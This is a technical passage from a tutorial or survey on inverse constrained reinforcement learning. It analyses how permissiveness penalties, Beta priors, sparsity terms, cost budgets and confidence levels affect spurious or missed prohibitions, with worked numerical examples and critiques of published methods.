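The reward cancels in this ratio because it is the same before and after ζ changes. Suppose a batch contains two trajectories, and ζ(τ) has since fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 for the first while staying the same for the second. Their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the first now has a third of the total weight in the nominal average instead of half.

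Small changes compound over long trajectories here too. A 0.1% drop in ζ at each of 1,000 steps reduces the trajectory's weight to 0.37, and a 1% drop at each step reduces it to about 0.00004. A few trajectories can then dominate the average, so the learner stops updating ζ early if the new distribution has moved too far from the old one.

The method measures distance with the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, so it sets a limit in each direction. The published settings limit the divergence of the old distribution from the new one to 10, and the reverse to 2.5. Even a divergence of 2.5 means that trajectory probabilities have changed by a factor of about 12 on a typical sample, so neither limit is tight.

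The derivation of the first limit contains an error. It defines ω as the old value over the new one, but then substitutes an expression that uses the new over the old. The resulting bound on the divergence is 2 log ω̄, where ω̄ is the average weight. If ζ has fallen since sampling, the average of the weights defined above is below 1 and the bound is negative, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. The exact value under the model is log ω̄ minus the average of log ω, which takes no more data to estimate. The bound for the reverse divergence is correct.

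### The penalty

Nothing so far prevents the network from forbidding everything outside the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues add a permissiveness regularizer to the objective:

R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum covers both the expert's trajectories and the nominal policy's. The regularizer strength δ is a constant that is at least 0 and less than 1. Training maximizes L(θ) + R(θ), so reducing ζ(τ) on a sampled trajectory helps only if it improves the fit, L(θ), by more than it lowers R(θ).

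Their stated reason for adding R is that a network trained on limited data tends to overfit, which here means mistaking accidental gaps in the demonstrations for rules. This describes the problem well when the expert is noisy, because more demonstrations would eventually fill the gaps. If the expert always takes the best route, more data would not help, and the penalty is still needed. The poster by Anwar and colleagues describes R more directly, as a penalty on over-constraining.

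The penalty and the likelihood both raise ζ on the expert's trajectories. They conflict only on the nominal policy's trajectories, where the likelihood lowers ζ and the penalty still raises it.

The penalty implies a particular definition of "least restrictive". If every ζ were exactly 0 or 1, then |1 − ζ(τ)| would be 1 for a trajectory with at least one forbidden pair and 0 for any other. R would then count forbidden trajectories, and one with fifty forbidden pairs would add no more to R than one with a single forbidden pair. This is closest to permitting the most trajectories, except that R counts only sampled ones. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe minimal constraints in continuous spaces in terms of sparse costs and suggest standard tools such as the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the costs. Applied to the steps of a trajectory, an ℓ1 penalty would count all fifty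 pairs.

### Places that no trajectory visits

The three-by-three grid introduced at the start shows a limitation of R. Set A forbids only the cell between start and goal, and set B also forbids the top row. If the expert and the nominal policy both take the starred path, neither visits the top row. Both sets then give every sampled trajectory the same ζ(τ), so R is equal for A and B, even though the penalty is intended to favour A. A noisier nominal policy would sometimes enter the top row, and R would then favour A, but only to the extent that the sample included such trajectories.

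In the top row, the value of ζ comes from generalization. The network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so when the penalty raises ζ along the sampled trajectories, it may also raise ζ elsewhere. How far this effect spreads depends on the network's architecture and inputs.

The published networks are small, with one hidden layer of 20 units or two layers of 40. Their hidden units use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, so the network's output settles at a constant far from the data in any direction. If a robot's demonstrations and trial runs teach the network that positions just beyond a wall are forbidden, it will probably forbid positions much further out as well. This is correct if the whole area beyond the wall is off limits, but not if the wall is a thin barrier with open floor behind it.

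The choice of inputs has a similar effect. In the earlier version, Anwar and colleagues gave one feasibility network only a robot's horizontal and vertical position as input. A prohibition learned at one speed and posture therefore applies at all speeds and postures, which is right for a wall but would be wrong for a speed limit.

Generalization matters more as training goes on, because nominal policies stop visiting prohibited steps and so stop producing evidence about them. Suppose the first nominal policy takes a shortcut of 50 steps, only one of which is truly forbidden, and the expert avoids the whole shortcut. The likelihood lowers ζ along all 50 steps, and the next nominal policy takes another route. From then on, no sampled trajectory includes the shortcut, so R cannot directly raise ζ on the 49 harmless steps.

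### Whole trajectories or single steps

Because ζ(τ) is a product, the penalty's effect on one step depends on ζ at all the others. The derivative of ζ(τ) with respect to ζ at one step is the product of ζ at the remaining steps. In a trajectory of 1,000 steps with ζ = 0.99 throughout, that product is about 0.00004, so the penalty has almost no effect on any step, even though each is almost fully permitted. With ζ = 0.999 throughout, the product is 0.37, and with ζ = 0.9999 it is 0.90.

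A newly initialized network is a harder case because its outputs usually start near 0.5, and the product of 200 such values is about 10⁻⁶⁰. A penalty on ζ(τ) therefore has no practical effect until training on the likelihood has raised ζ close to 1 along most of a trajectory.

The penalty can discourage a prohibition from forming, but it also does little to reverse one that has already formed. The same identity that simplified the likelihood gives ∇ζ(τ) = ζ(τ) ∇ log ζ(τ), so the penalty's gradient on a trajectory shrinks in proportion to ζ(τ), while the likelihood's gradient uses ∇ log ζ(τ) without that factor. Once ζ(τ) has fallen to 0.01, the penalty's gradient is at most a hundredth of what it would be on a fully permitted trajectory with the same ∇ log ζ(τ).

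A penalty on single steps would replace |1 − ζ(τ)| with the sum of |1 − ζ(s, a)| over the steps of the trajectory, so its pull on each ζ(s, a) would no longer depend on the other steps' values. This matters for finding a minimal constraint because the learner can make the 50-step shortcut a hundred times less likely either by forbidding one step almost completely or by reducing ζ a little at all 50.

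| | One sharp prohibition | Fifty faint ones |
|---|---|---|
| ζ at each step | 0.01 at one step, 1 at the others | 0.912 at every step |
| ζ(τ) for the shortcut | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on the whole trajectory, before multiplying by δ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Penalty summed over steps, before multiplying by δ | 0.99 | 4.40 |

The likelihood and the trajectory penalty are the same for these solutions. If all 50 pairs have separate values that start out equal, gradient descent will produce the faint version, because every value receives the same gradient. Only the penalty on steps favours the sharp prohibition, and it doesn't identify which of the 50 steps is forbidden.

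The faint version also makes errors harder to count. If a pair is classed as forbidden when ζ is below 0.5, the shortcut has no forbidden pairs, even though the nominal policy avoids it. If another task crosses five of the same steps, the product of their ζ values is 0.63, which could be low enough for a strict budget to keep the agent out.

The formula also does not specify how δ should scale with the amount of data. L averages over trajectories but R, as written, sums over them, so the same δ would have more weight as trajectories are added. If R were also an average, the effect of δ would not depend on the number of trajectories. This would also explain the upper limit on δ, since at δ = 1 the penalty would exactly cancel the likelihood's push against a fully permitted nominal trajectory.

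### Experiments on a track and two robots

The published experiments learn constraints in three environments, with these settings:

| | LapGridWorld | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| Steps per trajectory | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hidden units in the feasibility network | 20 | 20 | 40 and 40 |
| Regularizer strength δ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product if ζ is 0.99 at every step | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |

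LapGridWorld is a closed track on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to complete laps, as the expert does. An agent trained on the reward alone instead steps on and off one dollar tile repeatedly and earns more than the expert. The known reward therefore describes the task poorly, and the learned constraint has to compensate.

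In the earlier version, the true environment gave 12 points per lap, and every attempt to move anticlockwise counted as a violation. A narrower rule that forbids only stepping backwards onto or off a dollar tile would also stop the cheating. Because the test uses the broader rule as the true one, a learner that forbids all anticlockwise moves makes no spurious prohibitions by this standard.

The two robots earn reward for the distance they cover in any direction. In the earlier version's HalfCheetah task, a solid wall stood 5 units in front of the starting point, and episodes ended if the robot got past it. The expert always ran backwards, while an agent trained without the constraint ran in both directions.

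A learner cannot tell from these demonstrations where the wall is. The expert never enters the free stretch between the start and the wall, and an unconstrained agent running forwards crosses that stretch before reaching the forbidden region. The learner could therefore forbid everything in front of the starting point and still match the expert perfectly. Neither of the reported measures would reveal the mistake, because running backwards avoids all violations and loses no reward. The trajectory penalty would not help either, since a forward run that passes the wall counts as one forbidden trajectory wherever the prohibition begins.

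The earlier version also included the two bridges and a variant with three, in which the expert always took the middle one. Anwar and colleagues made the two-bridge task easier to learn from by multiplying the reward by 20 in the area beyond the lower bridge. The expert then gave up a great deal of reward by taking a detour, which was strong evidence of a prohibition. Averaged over three random seeds, the agents' reward in the true environment rose during training and their violations fell. On the two-bridge task, one demonstration was enough to reach expert performance.

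### Moving the constraint to another robot

A constraint that belongs to the environment should also hold for other agents. Anwar and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that their constraints transfer to agents with different bodies or different rewards. They tested this by moving the constraint from Ant, a four-legged robot, to a copy with two disabled legs and to a simple point-like robot. The point robot had a different task from the original Ant, earning the highest reward for circling the origin at a distance of about 10 units.

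This is a harder test of permissiveness than the original tasks. A new body or reward can take the agent to states that neither the first expert nor the first nominal policy visited often, so needless prohibitions there can hurt its performance.

The comparison methods were a binary classifier and a method modelled on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner for passing as the expert. Both methods' constraints prevented violations but reduced reward. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to over-constraint, which a classifier naturally produces because, when trained on equal amounts of expert and nominal data, it does best by giving each state-action pair a value equal to the expert's share of the visits. A harmless pair that only the nominal policy visits then gets a value of 0.

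The result supports their method over the two baselines, but it is weaker evidence for the penalty. The methods differ in their training objectives, so a higher reward could come from the likelihood, from the repeated retraining of the policy or from δ. Separating these effects would require a transfer test of the same method with δ set to zero.

The earlier version gives some evidence that the penalty did not remove all spurious prohibitions. In that version, Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint from HalfCheetah to Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, using the network trained only on position. Walker2d committed no violations during training, even before it had learned to move well. They explain that ζ is usually more conservative than the true constraint because it also forbids pairs close to the forbidden ones. This safety margin is useful around a wall, but on both sides of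 a narrow doorway it could block the only way through.

### Which parts of the method were tested

The published ablations remove importance sampling and early stopping one at a time, but do not vary δ. The earlier version had already found that reusing trajectories without importance weights made training fail or left the agent with a low reward, while reusing them with the weights made it learn faster. These experiments measure the speed and stability of training, not which pairs the learner forbids.

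The earlier version did vary δ on the two bridges, and it mapped ζ for each of the four moves. As δ increased, the network forbade less, and at δ = 1 it forbade nothing. This is direct evidence that the penalty works in the intended direction, but the maps cover only one small task and don't include counts of spurious or missed prohibitions.

The expert's route over the upper bridge takes nearly 70 moves. If ζ averaged 0.9 along that route, the product of its values would be below 0.001, and a penalty on whole trajectories would have almost no effect. For δ to have had a visible effect, either ζ was very close to 1 along most of the sampled trajectories or the penalty acted on single steps.

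## Other ways neural methods favour permission

The penalty that Anwar and colleagues place on whole trajectories weakens as trajectories get longer, and it never directly raises ζ at a pair that no sampled trajectory visits. Several later neural methods avoid the first problem by limiting prohibitions at single steps. Most later methods still act only on pairs that the expert or the nominal policy visits, and some protect only the expert's pairs.

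### A prior over feasibility

In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues propose variational ICRL, which learns a probability distribution over ζ(s, a) instead of a single value. For each pair (s, a), the network outputs two positive numbers, m and n, which set the shape of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is m/(m + n), and it gets narrower as m + n grows. Beta(1, 1) makes every value of ζ equally likely, while Beta(9, 1) has most of its mass near 1 and Beta(1, 9) near 0.

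Bayes' rule would combine the demonstrations with a prior, which is a distribution over ζ chosen before seeing any data. The exact calculation is intractable for high-dimensional inputs, so the method looks for the closest distribution q that the network can represent. This is equivalent to maximizing the evidence lower bound:

E_q[log P(demonstrations | ζ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first part is the maximum-entropy log-likelihood, averaged over q. The second is a charge for departing from the prior. For one pair with the prior Beta(m₀, n₀), the charge is

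KL = log [Γ(m + n) / Γ(m₀ + n₀)] + log [Γ(m₀) Γ(n₀) / (Γ(m) Γ(n))] + (m − m₀)[ψ(m) − ψ(m + n)] + (n − n₀)[ψ(n) − ψ(m + n)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. The penalty is in nats, the same unit as a log-likelihood with natural logarithms. A distribution with a penalty of 1 nat is therefore worth choosing only if it makes the demonstrations at least about 2.7 times as likely.

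A prior with a mean near 1 favours permission. Liu and colleagues give their model settings only in their published code, so the prior used here, Beta(9, 1), is only an illustration. With this prior, the two logarithms contribute −2.2 and the third term contributes 8 for the flat Beta(1, 1), a total of 5.8 nats.

| Learned distribution | Mean of ζ | Cost in nats under a Beta(9, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
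| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 21.7 |

The regularizer pulls ζ towards the prior, not towards 1, so it penalizes Beta(99, 1) even though that distribution is more permissive. It also penalizes Beta(90, 10) by 0.8 nats, because that distribution is narrower than the prior despite having the same mean. According to Liu and colleagues, this control over the variance is what the method adds to the original penalty.

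In the two-bridge example, replacing the prior on the lower bridge with Beta(1, 9) raises the log-likelihood by about 1.05 nats per demonstration, if each distribution is treated as its mean. If the prior counted only once, as Bayes' rule requires, 21 demonstrations would justify the prohibition. But to make training in small batches easier, the method sums the KL over the pairs in the data, so it counts a pair's KL once for every trajectory the pair appears in. If seven of ten nominal trajectories use the lower bridge, the KL penalty for Beta(1, 9) there is 152 nats, while ten demonstrations raise the log-likelihood by only about 10. Collecting more nominal trajectories and demonstrations would not change the balance. The prior therefore has to be much weaker, or the implementation has to scale the KL penalty down.

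The sum over pairs also determines where the prior acts. The survey by Liu and colleagues repeats the formula and defines the data as the demonstrations plus the nominal policy's trajectories. On that definition, the prior reaches the same pairs as the original penalty, but its pull on each pair does not depend on ζ at the other steps. (If the sum covered only the demonstrations, the prior would never act on a shortcut that the expert avoids.)

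Because values of ζ multiply along a trajectory, a prior for single steps has to be extremely permissive in long tasks. For the product to stay at 0.5 over 1,000 steps, the prior's mean would have to be about 0.9993, as with Beta(1442, 1).

### Why a permissive prior can still produce a cautious policy

According to Liu and colleagues, variational ICRL has low violation rates because the agent has to satisfy all the constraints sampled from the distribution. The least permissive sample therefore matters most. With ten samples from Beta(9, 1), the lowest is typically about 0.74, well below the mean of 0.9. With ten samples from the flat Beta(1, 1), it is about 0.07, so the policy would treat an undecided pair as almost forbidden.

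The penalty on narrow distributions makes this worse. The minimum of ten samples from Beta(90, 10) would typically be 0.85, but the prior penalizes a distribution that narrow. Even a prior that favours permission on average can therefore keep the distribution wide enough for the policy to stay cautious.

The effect depends on how the implementation uses the samples. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), describes earlier Bayesian methods, including variational ICRL, as returning the mean constraint. Using the mean would give an undecided pair a feasibility of 0.5 instead of 0.07, with the same network and prior.

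The survey also covers a different way to handle limited data, by Xu and Liu (2024). Their method generates extra trajectories labelled feasible or infeasible, and adds the feasible ones to the expert's data and the infeasible ones to the nominal data. This can provide evidence that places neither policy has visited are permitted, but the evidence is only as reliable as the labels.

### Sparsity penalties

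A sparse cost function is zero at most state-action pairs. With c = 1 − ζ as the cost, the ℓ1 norm gives the penalty α Σ |c(s, a)|, where α again sets how heavily a prohibition is penalized. This penalty pushes large and small costs toward zero with equal strength, so it can reduce a small cost to exactly zero if the data support it only weakly. A squared penalty, α Σ c(s, a)², pushes less as the cost shrinks, so it tends to leave many costs small but nonzero.

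The survey by Liu and colleagues also mentions methods that define the cost as −log ζ, which changes what a sparsity penalty favours. The table again uses the 50-step shortcut, which the learner can make a hundred times less likely with one strong prohibition or fifty weak ones.

| Penalty, before multiplying by α | ζ = 0.01 at one step | ζ = 0.912 at all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1 − ζ | 0.99 | 4.40 |
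| Sum of (1 − ζ)² | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Sum of −log ζ | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Only the first penalty favours the sharp prohibition. The squared penalty favours the faint ones, and the logarithmic penalty is the same for both because it depends only on the product of the values. The illustrative Beta(9, 1) prior also favours faint prohibitions, since 0.912 is very close to its mean.

A sigmoid output weakens the ℓ1 penalty when ζ is near 0 or 1. The network adjusts the sigmoid's input, and the penalty's gradient with respect to that input has magnitude αζ(1 − ζ), which is largest at ζ = 0.5. For a pair that the network has already forbidden, with ζ = 0.01, the gradient is only 4% of its maximum.

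The effect of a sparsity penalty depends on which pairs it sums over. Summing over sampled trajectories gives the same coverage as before. Drawing pairs at random from the whole space would also raise ζ in the unvisited top row of the three-by-three grid, where the trajectory penalty could not distinguish the two constraint sets. For a robot with 18 numbers in its state, however, most random combinations would be postures it can never take, so much of the penalty would apply to pairs that don't matter.

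(The survey's version of the objective adds the penalty of Anwar and colleagues instead of subtracting it, which would reward prohibitions if someone implemented it literally.)

The survey also counts the maximum-entropy model of an imperfect expert as an indirect form of regularization, because the model affects the constraint only through the policy.

### A cap on the expert's cost

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn soft constraints, such as using no more than three units of energy per trip on average. They fix a budget b in advance and learn a cost function c to go with it. Their method alternates between two steps:

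1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is at most b, and add it to a collection of all the policies found so far.
2. Change c to raise the average cost of the policies in the collection, while keeping the expert's average cost at or below b.

In practice, the second step minimizes

−(average cost of the collected policies) + w × max(0, expert's average cost − b)

where w is a large weight. The second term is zero as long as the expert stays within the budget. Once the expert goes over it, the term lowers the cost of the pairs in the demonstrations.

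This protects the expert's behaviour, but nothing in the formula keeps costs low elsewhere. On the 50-step shortcut, the first term pushes all fifty costs towards the maximum of 1. It continues to do so after the current policy has moved away, because the collection still includes the old policy. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the expert's policy, and explain that it eventually makes everything except the expert's behaviour infeasible, which is close to the trivial solution that regularizers are meant to prevent.

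The proof also shows that matching the expert's policy is weak evidence of having found the true constraint. It uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's cost equals the budget. In the two-bridge example, the lower bridge has a reward of 10, the upper bridge has a reward of 9 and the budget is 0.99, so this cost would be 1.1 on the lower bridge and 0.99 on the upper one. The lower bridge is over budget, so the constraint fully explains the detour, but it only forbids earning more than the expert did. The proof assumes that rewards are non-negative, there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly what the expert earns.

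Two practical features limit how far the costs spread. Training stops once the learner's visits resemble the expert's closely enough. The method also gives less weight to expert-like trajectories when it raises costs. It identifies them with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable a data point is, trained on the expert's state-action pairs. A step counts as unlike the expert if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average. If 20 of a trajectory's 100 steps are unlike the expert, the trajectory gets a weight of 0.2. These features may help explain why Gaurav and colleagues found sharp constraints without a regularizer in their simpler tests.

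A larger budget gives the policy more room but makes the map of costs look more restrictive. Doubling both b and all the costs would leave the constraint unchanged, but a sigmoid caps each cost at 1, so the costs cannot grow along with the budget. Ignoring discounting, an expert who always takes the same route cannot cross any pairs with a cost of 1 when b is 0.99, but can cross two at 2.99 and five at 5.99. When Gaurav and colleagues compared these three budgets on two seven-by-seven grids, larger ones produced more pairs with high costs. Anyone who counts high-cost pairs as forbidden would therefore find more spurious prohibitions with a larger budget.

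The cap also depends on the expert having had a good reason for every detour. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn constraints that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. For example, a driver who takes a slow route out of habit would appear to be following a rule against faster ones.

### Matching features within a budget

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe behaviour with features, which are non-negative numbers computed from each state-action pair. A hand-made feature might be 1 whenever a car exceeds a certain speed. The policy maximizes reward and entropy, and the aim is to keep each feature's average from exceeding the expert's by more than a budget α. The cost of a pair is a weighted sum of its features:

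c(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + ...

A weight rises when its feature appears more under the nominal policy than under the expert, falls when it appears less, and never goes below zero. Each weight applies to every pair with that feature, so changing it can extend or remove a prohibition far beyond the sampled trajectories.

The budget in this method is equivalent to a sparsity penalty. Turning the limit on each feature into a penalty, with the weights as multipliers, adds α(w₁ + w₂ + ...), an ℓ1 penalty, to the objective minimized over the weights. Suppose a feature appears on average 2 times per trajectory in the expert's demonstrations and 2.3 times under the nominal policy. Its weight rises if α is 0 but falls towards zero if α is 0.5, so a small difference that may be due to chance does not become a constraint.

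Baert and colleagues set α to 0 in every experiment, which removes this protection. With the sign in their published equations, a positive α would have the opposite effect, raising the weights even when the expert and the learner matched. The weights start at 1 and the features come from a network with a sigmoid output, so every pair begins with some cost. Training removes a cost only when there is evidence against it, either by lowering a weight or by changing the feature network so that the expert's pairs score lower.

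The causal-entropy model reduces spurious prohibitions caused by luck. The older maximum-entropy model scores whole trajectories, so it treats a lucky outcome partly as something the agent chose. The causal-entropy model counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows at each step.

For example, suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 5 and otherwise gives nothing, while a safe action always gives 1. With the expert's carefulness β at 1, the older model weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward. The gamble's total weight is 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 = 15.7 and the safe action's is e = 2.7, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 85% of the time. The causal model compares the average rewards, 0.5 and 1, and predicts a gamble only 38% of the time. If the expert always plays safe, then under the older model each choice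 adds 1.92 nats of evidence that gambling is forbidden, compared with only 0.47 under the causal model.

### Constraint learning as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Most ICRL methods solve three nested problems, choosing a cost function, a multiplier that sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and a policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the multiplier is unnecessary if the learner can scale its cost function freely. For example, a cost of 0.2 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with no multiplier. Removing the multiplier leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner looks for a correction to the known reward that makes the expert's behaviour look best.

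They then add four adjustments. Only the first two affect what the learner forbids:

- **Clipping** keeps each cost within a fixed positive range. The lower limit stops the learned term from becoming a bonus that attracts the agent to certain places. The upper limit restricts how severe a cost can be, but not how many pairs have one.
- **An L2 penalty** replaces clipping and adds the average squared cost of the expert's pairs to the loss.
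- **Separate critics** estimate future reward and future cost with different networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing.
- **Resets** periodically reinitialize the last layer of a network, so that early training without much of a constraint has less influence later.

With the L2 penalty, the cost network minimizes

(expert's average cost) − (nominal policy's average cost) + (expert's average squared cost)

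If each pair has its own adjustable cost, the best value is easy to work out. Let the expert spend a share p of its steps at a pair and the nominal policy a larger share q. The pair contributes (p − q)c + pc² to the loss, which is lowest at c = (q − p)/(2p). With q at 5%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Expert's share of steps at the pair | Cost that minimizes the loss |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.33 |
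| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 24.5 |
| 0 | No limit |

The L2 penalty is strongest where the expert goes often, which is where there was already the least doubt about what is permitted. Where the expert never goes, the cost grows until the nominal policy stops going there, and nothing lowers it afterwards. Hugessen and colleagues intend this, reasoning that only the expert's state-action pairs are known to be safe. In their tests, the L2 penalty improved reward more than any other adjustment, but it cannot favour the smaller of two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits.

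Liu and colleagues object in their survey that a cost learned as part of the reward is hard to transfer to new tasks. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the learned function is the constraint up to a scaling factor, so a new task only needs a new multiplier. This works for hard constraints, because a budget of zero rules out the same pairs whatever the scale. But a zero budget also rules out every pair with even a small learned cost, and the squared penalty tends to leave small costs in place. With a positive budget, the scale matters, and someone has to choose it again for the new task.

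### A confidence level that favours prohibition

Subramanian and colleagues have the opposite concern, that a learned constraint may be too loose. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level κ, such as 90%, and the goal is to learn a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one with that probability.

Like variational ICRL, the method uses a Beta distribution, but it models the feasibility of a whole trajectory. In the paper's lane-change example, feasibility is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. The method then replaces ζ(τ) in the likelihood with the 1 − κ quantile of the distribution. At 90% confidence (κ = 0.9), the true feasibility has a 10% chance of falling below this value.

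A network produces the distribution by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison adds a number between 0 and 1 to the evidence that the trajectory is feasible, and another to the evidence that it is not. Beta(9, 1) corresponds roughly to eight comparisons that fully support feasibility, and Beta(99, 1) to 98. The table gives the resulting feasibility at the four confidence levels that Subramanian and colleagues compared on a simulated walking robot.

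| Confidence level | No evidence, Beta(1, 1) | Some evidence, Beta(9, 1) | Much evidence, Beta(99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.988 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.977 |

At high confidence, a trajectory unlike any demonstration is nearly forbidden until there is evidence to the contrary. The permissiveness regularizer has the opposite default, permitting such a trajectory unless forbidding it helps explain the expert's behaviour. With enough relevant demonstrations, the choice of κ hardly matters.

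The quantile still favours permission, since it is the highest feasibility value that meets the confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues therefore describe their result as the least constraining constraint that meets that level. However, the likelihood that trains the Beta distribution has no term penalising prohibitions, so it can still reward spurious ones.

The method also helps the user decide whether there are enough demonstrations. If a policy trained under the constraint earns less reward than the user requires, the user can collect more demonstrations, which should narrow the distribution and loosen the constraint at the same κ. This treats low reward as a sign of too few demonstrations, although a true constraint can also make high reward impossible.

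The stated confidence is only as accurate as the learned distribution. It also measures something different from the violation rate, although Subramanian and colleagues point to violation rates below 30% as consistent with a confidence level of 70%. If 30% of learned constraints were too loose, the resulting policies might break the true constraint on every trajectory or on none, depending on where those constraints were too loose.

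The table below compares these methods with the original trajectory penalty.

| Device | What it penalizes | Where it acts | What the user can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory penalty | 1 − ζ(τ) | Sampled expert and nominal trajectories | δ |
| Beta prior (variational ICRL) | Distance from the prior at each pair | Pairs in the training data | The prior's two parameters |
| ℓ1 penalty | Total cost | Whichever pairs the sum includes | α |
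| Cap on the expert's cost | Expert's average cost above the budget | The expert's pairs | b, though a higher value produces more high-cost pairs |
| Feature budget | Total feature weight, if α is above 0 | Every pair that shares a feature | α, set to 0 in the experiments |
| L2 penalty on the expert's pairs | Squared cost | The expert's pairs | Nothing in the published formula, where its weight is 1 |
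| Confidence level | Nothing; lowers feasibility under uncertainty | Mostly trajectories unlike the demonstrations | κ, where a lower value permits more |

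## How the strength of the penalty trades one error for the other

Most of these methods have a setting, such as δ, α or the parameters of a prior, that controls how readily the learner infers prohibitions. Favouring permission too weakly leaves spurious prohibitions in place, while favouring it too strongly makes the learner miss real ones. For a simple penalty per prohibition, Bayes' rule gives the right value. The effect of δ is harder to predict because it depends on how often the expert and the learner visit each pair and on what happened earlier in training.

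### A price as a prior belief

A learner that charges α per prohibition looks for the constraint set C that maximizes

log P(demonstrations | C) − α|C|

Up to a constant, this is the log-probability of C given the demonstrations, if the probability of C before seeing them was proportional to exp(−α|C|). Each extra prohibition then makes a set less plausible by a factor of e^α. Assuming that each pair has an independent probability q of being forbidden gives the same prior, with

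α = log[(1 − q) / q]

A penalty of 4.6 per forbidden pair amounts to expecting 1% of pairs to be forbidden, a penalty of 2.2 to expecting 10%, and a penalty of 0 to expecting 50%. Anwar and colleagues, like Scobee and Sastry before them, treat all constraint sets as equally plausible in advance, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0. On a nine-by-nine grid, this assumption means expecting about 40 of the 81 cells to be forbidden.

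Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold acts as a penalty per demonstration, so the same threshold can imply very different assumptions about how many candidates are forbidden. At their setting of 0.1, the hundred demonstrations in their grid experiment bring the total penalty to 10, which is equivalent to assuming that about one candidate in 22,000 is forbidden. In their experiment with people walking around an obstacle, sixteen demonstrations bring it to 1.6, which is equivalent to assuming that about one in six is.

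A true prior does not change with the number of demonstrations. The four-route example needed a growing penalty only because the model assigned some probability to mistakes that the expert never made, so each demonstration added a little false evidence. If β matches how careful the expert actually is, a fixed penalty is enough.

The neural penalty resembles a prior but differs from one in two ways. The likelihood L is an average over N demonstrations, so multiplying the objective by N gives the total log-likelihood and a penalty of strength Nδ. The implied belief that prohibitions are rare therefore gets stronger as demonstrations accumulate. The penalty also counts trajectories from the current nominal policy, so the amount it adds for a given prohibition changes whenever the policy does.

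### When a missed prohibition costs more

The most probable constraint set is the right choice only if both errors are equally bad. Let M be the cost of missing a real prohibition and S the cost of adding a spurious one. If forbidding a pair raises the total log-likelihood by G, the odds that the pair is truly forbidden are e^(G − α). Forbidding it has the lower expected cost when those odds exceed S/M. Taking logarithms gives the rule: forbid the pair if

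G > α − log(M/S)

The learner should therefore reduce its price by the logarithm of the cost ratio. The table shows the resulting price.

| Share of pairs expected to be forbidden | M = S | M = 10 S | M = 100 S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If 1% of a warehouse floor is off limits and a collision is a hundred times as bad as a needless detour, the right penalty is almost zero, and any evidence justifies forbidding a state-action pair. If the penalty is negative, the learner should forbid a pair even without evidence.

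This rule doesn't depend on how often an agent would enter the pair. A missed or spurious prohibition does harm only if the agent would enter the pair when allowed to, so the probability of entering cancels out of M/S.

The rule simplifies the problem by treating pairs one at a time. Once a learner has forbidden the hall in the delivery example, most of the evidence for also forbidding the doors disappears, so G has to be recalculated after each addition. The harm from spurious prohibitions may not simply add up either, since the tenth is much worse than the ninth if it closes the last remaining route.

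### Where the two forces balance

Anwar and colleagues do not calculate how large δ must be to keep a pair permitted. The calculation below, which is not a published result, simplifies their objective by giving each trajectory a single step, averaging both the likelihood and the penalty over trajectories, and holding the nominal policy fixed while ζ changes.

Let p_E be the share of the expert's trajectories that use a certain pair, and p_N the share of the learner's. If the pair has its own adjustable ζ, it contributes

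(p_E − p_N) log ζ + δ(p_E + p_N) ζ

to the objective, apart from a constant. The first term comes from the likelihood and the second from the penalty. The slope with respect to ζ is

(p_E − p_N)/ζ + δ(p_E + p_N)

If the expert uses the pair at least as often as the learner, neither term pushes ζ down.

If only the learner uses the pair, the slope is p_N(δ − 1/ζ). Since ζ is at most 1, the slope is negative for every δ below 1, and the pair ends up forbidden even if it is a harmless shortcut that the expert happens never to take. The penalty only slows the fall in ζ, by a fraction δζ. At δ = 0.5, the fall is about 50% slower when ζ is near 1, 25% slower when ζ is 0.5, and 5% slower when ζ is 0.1.

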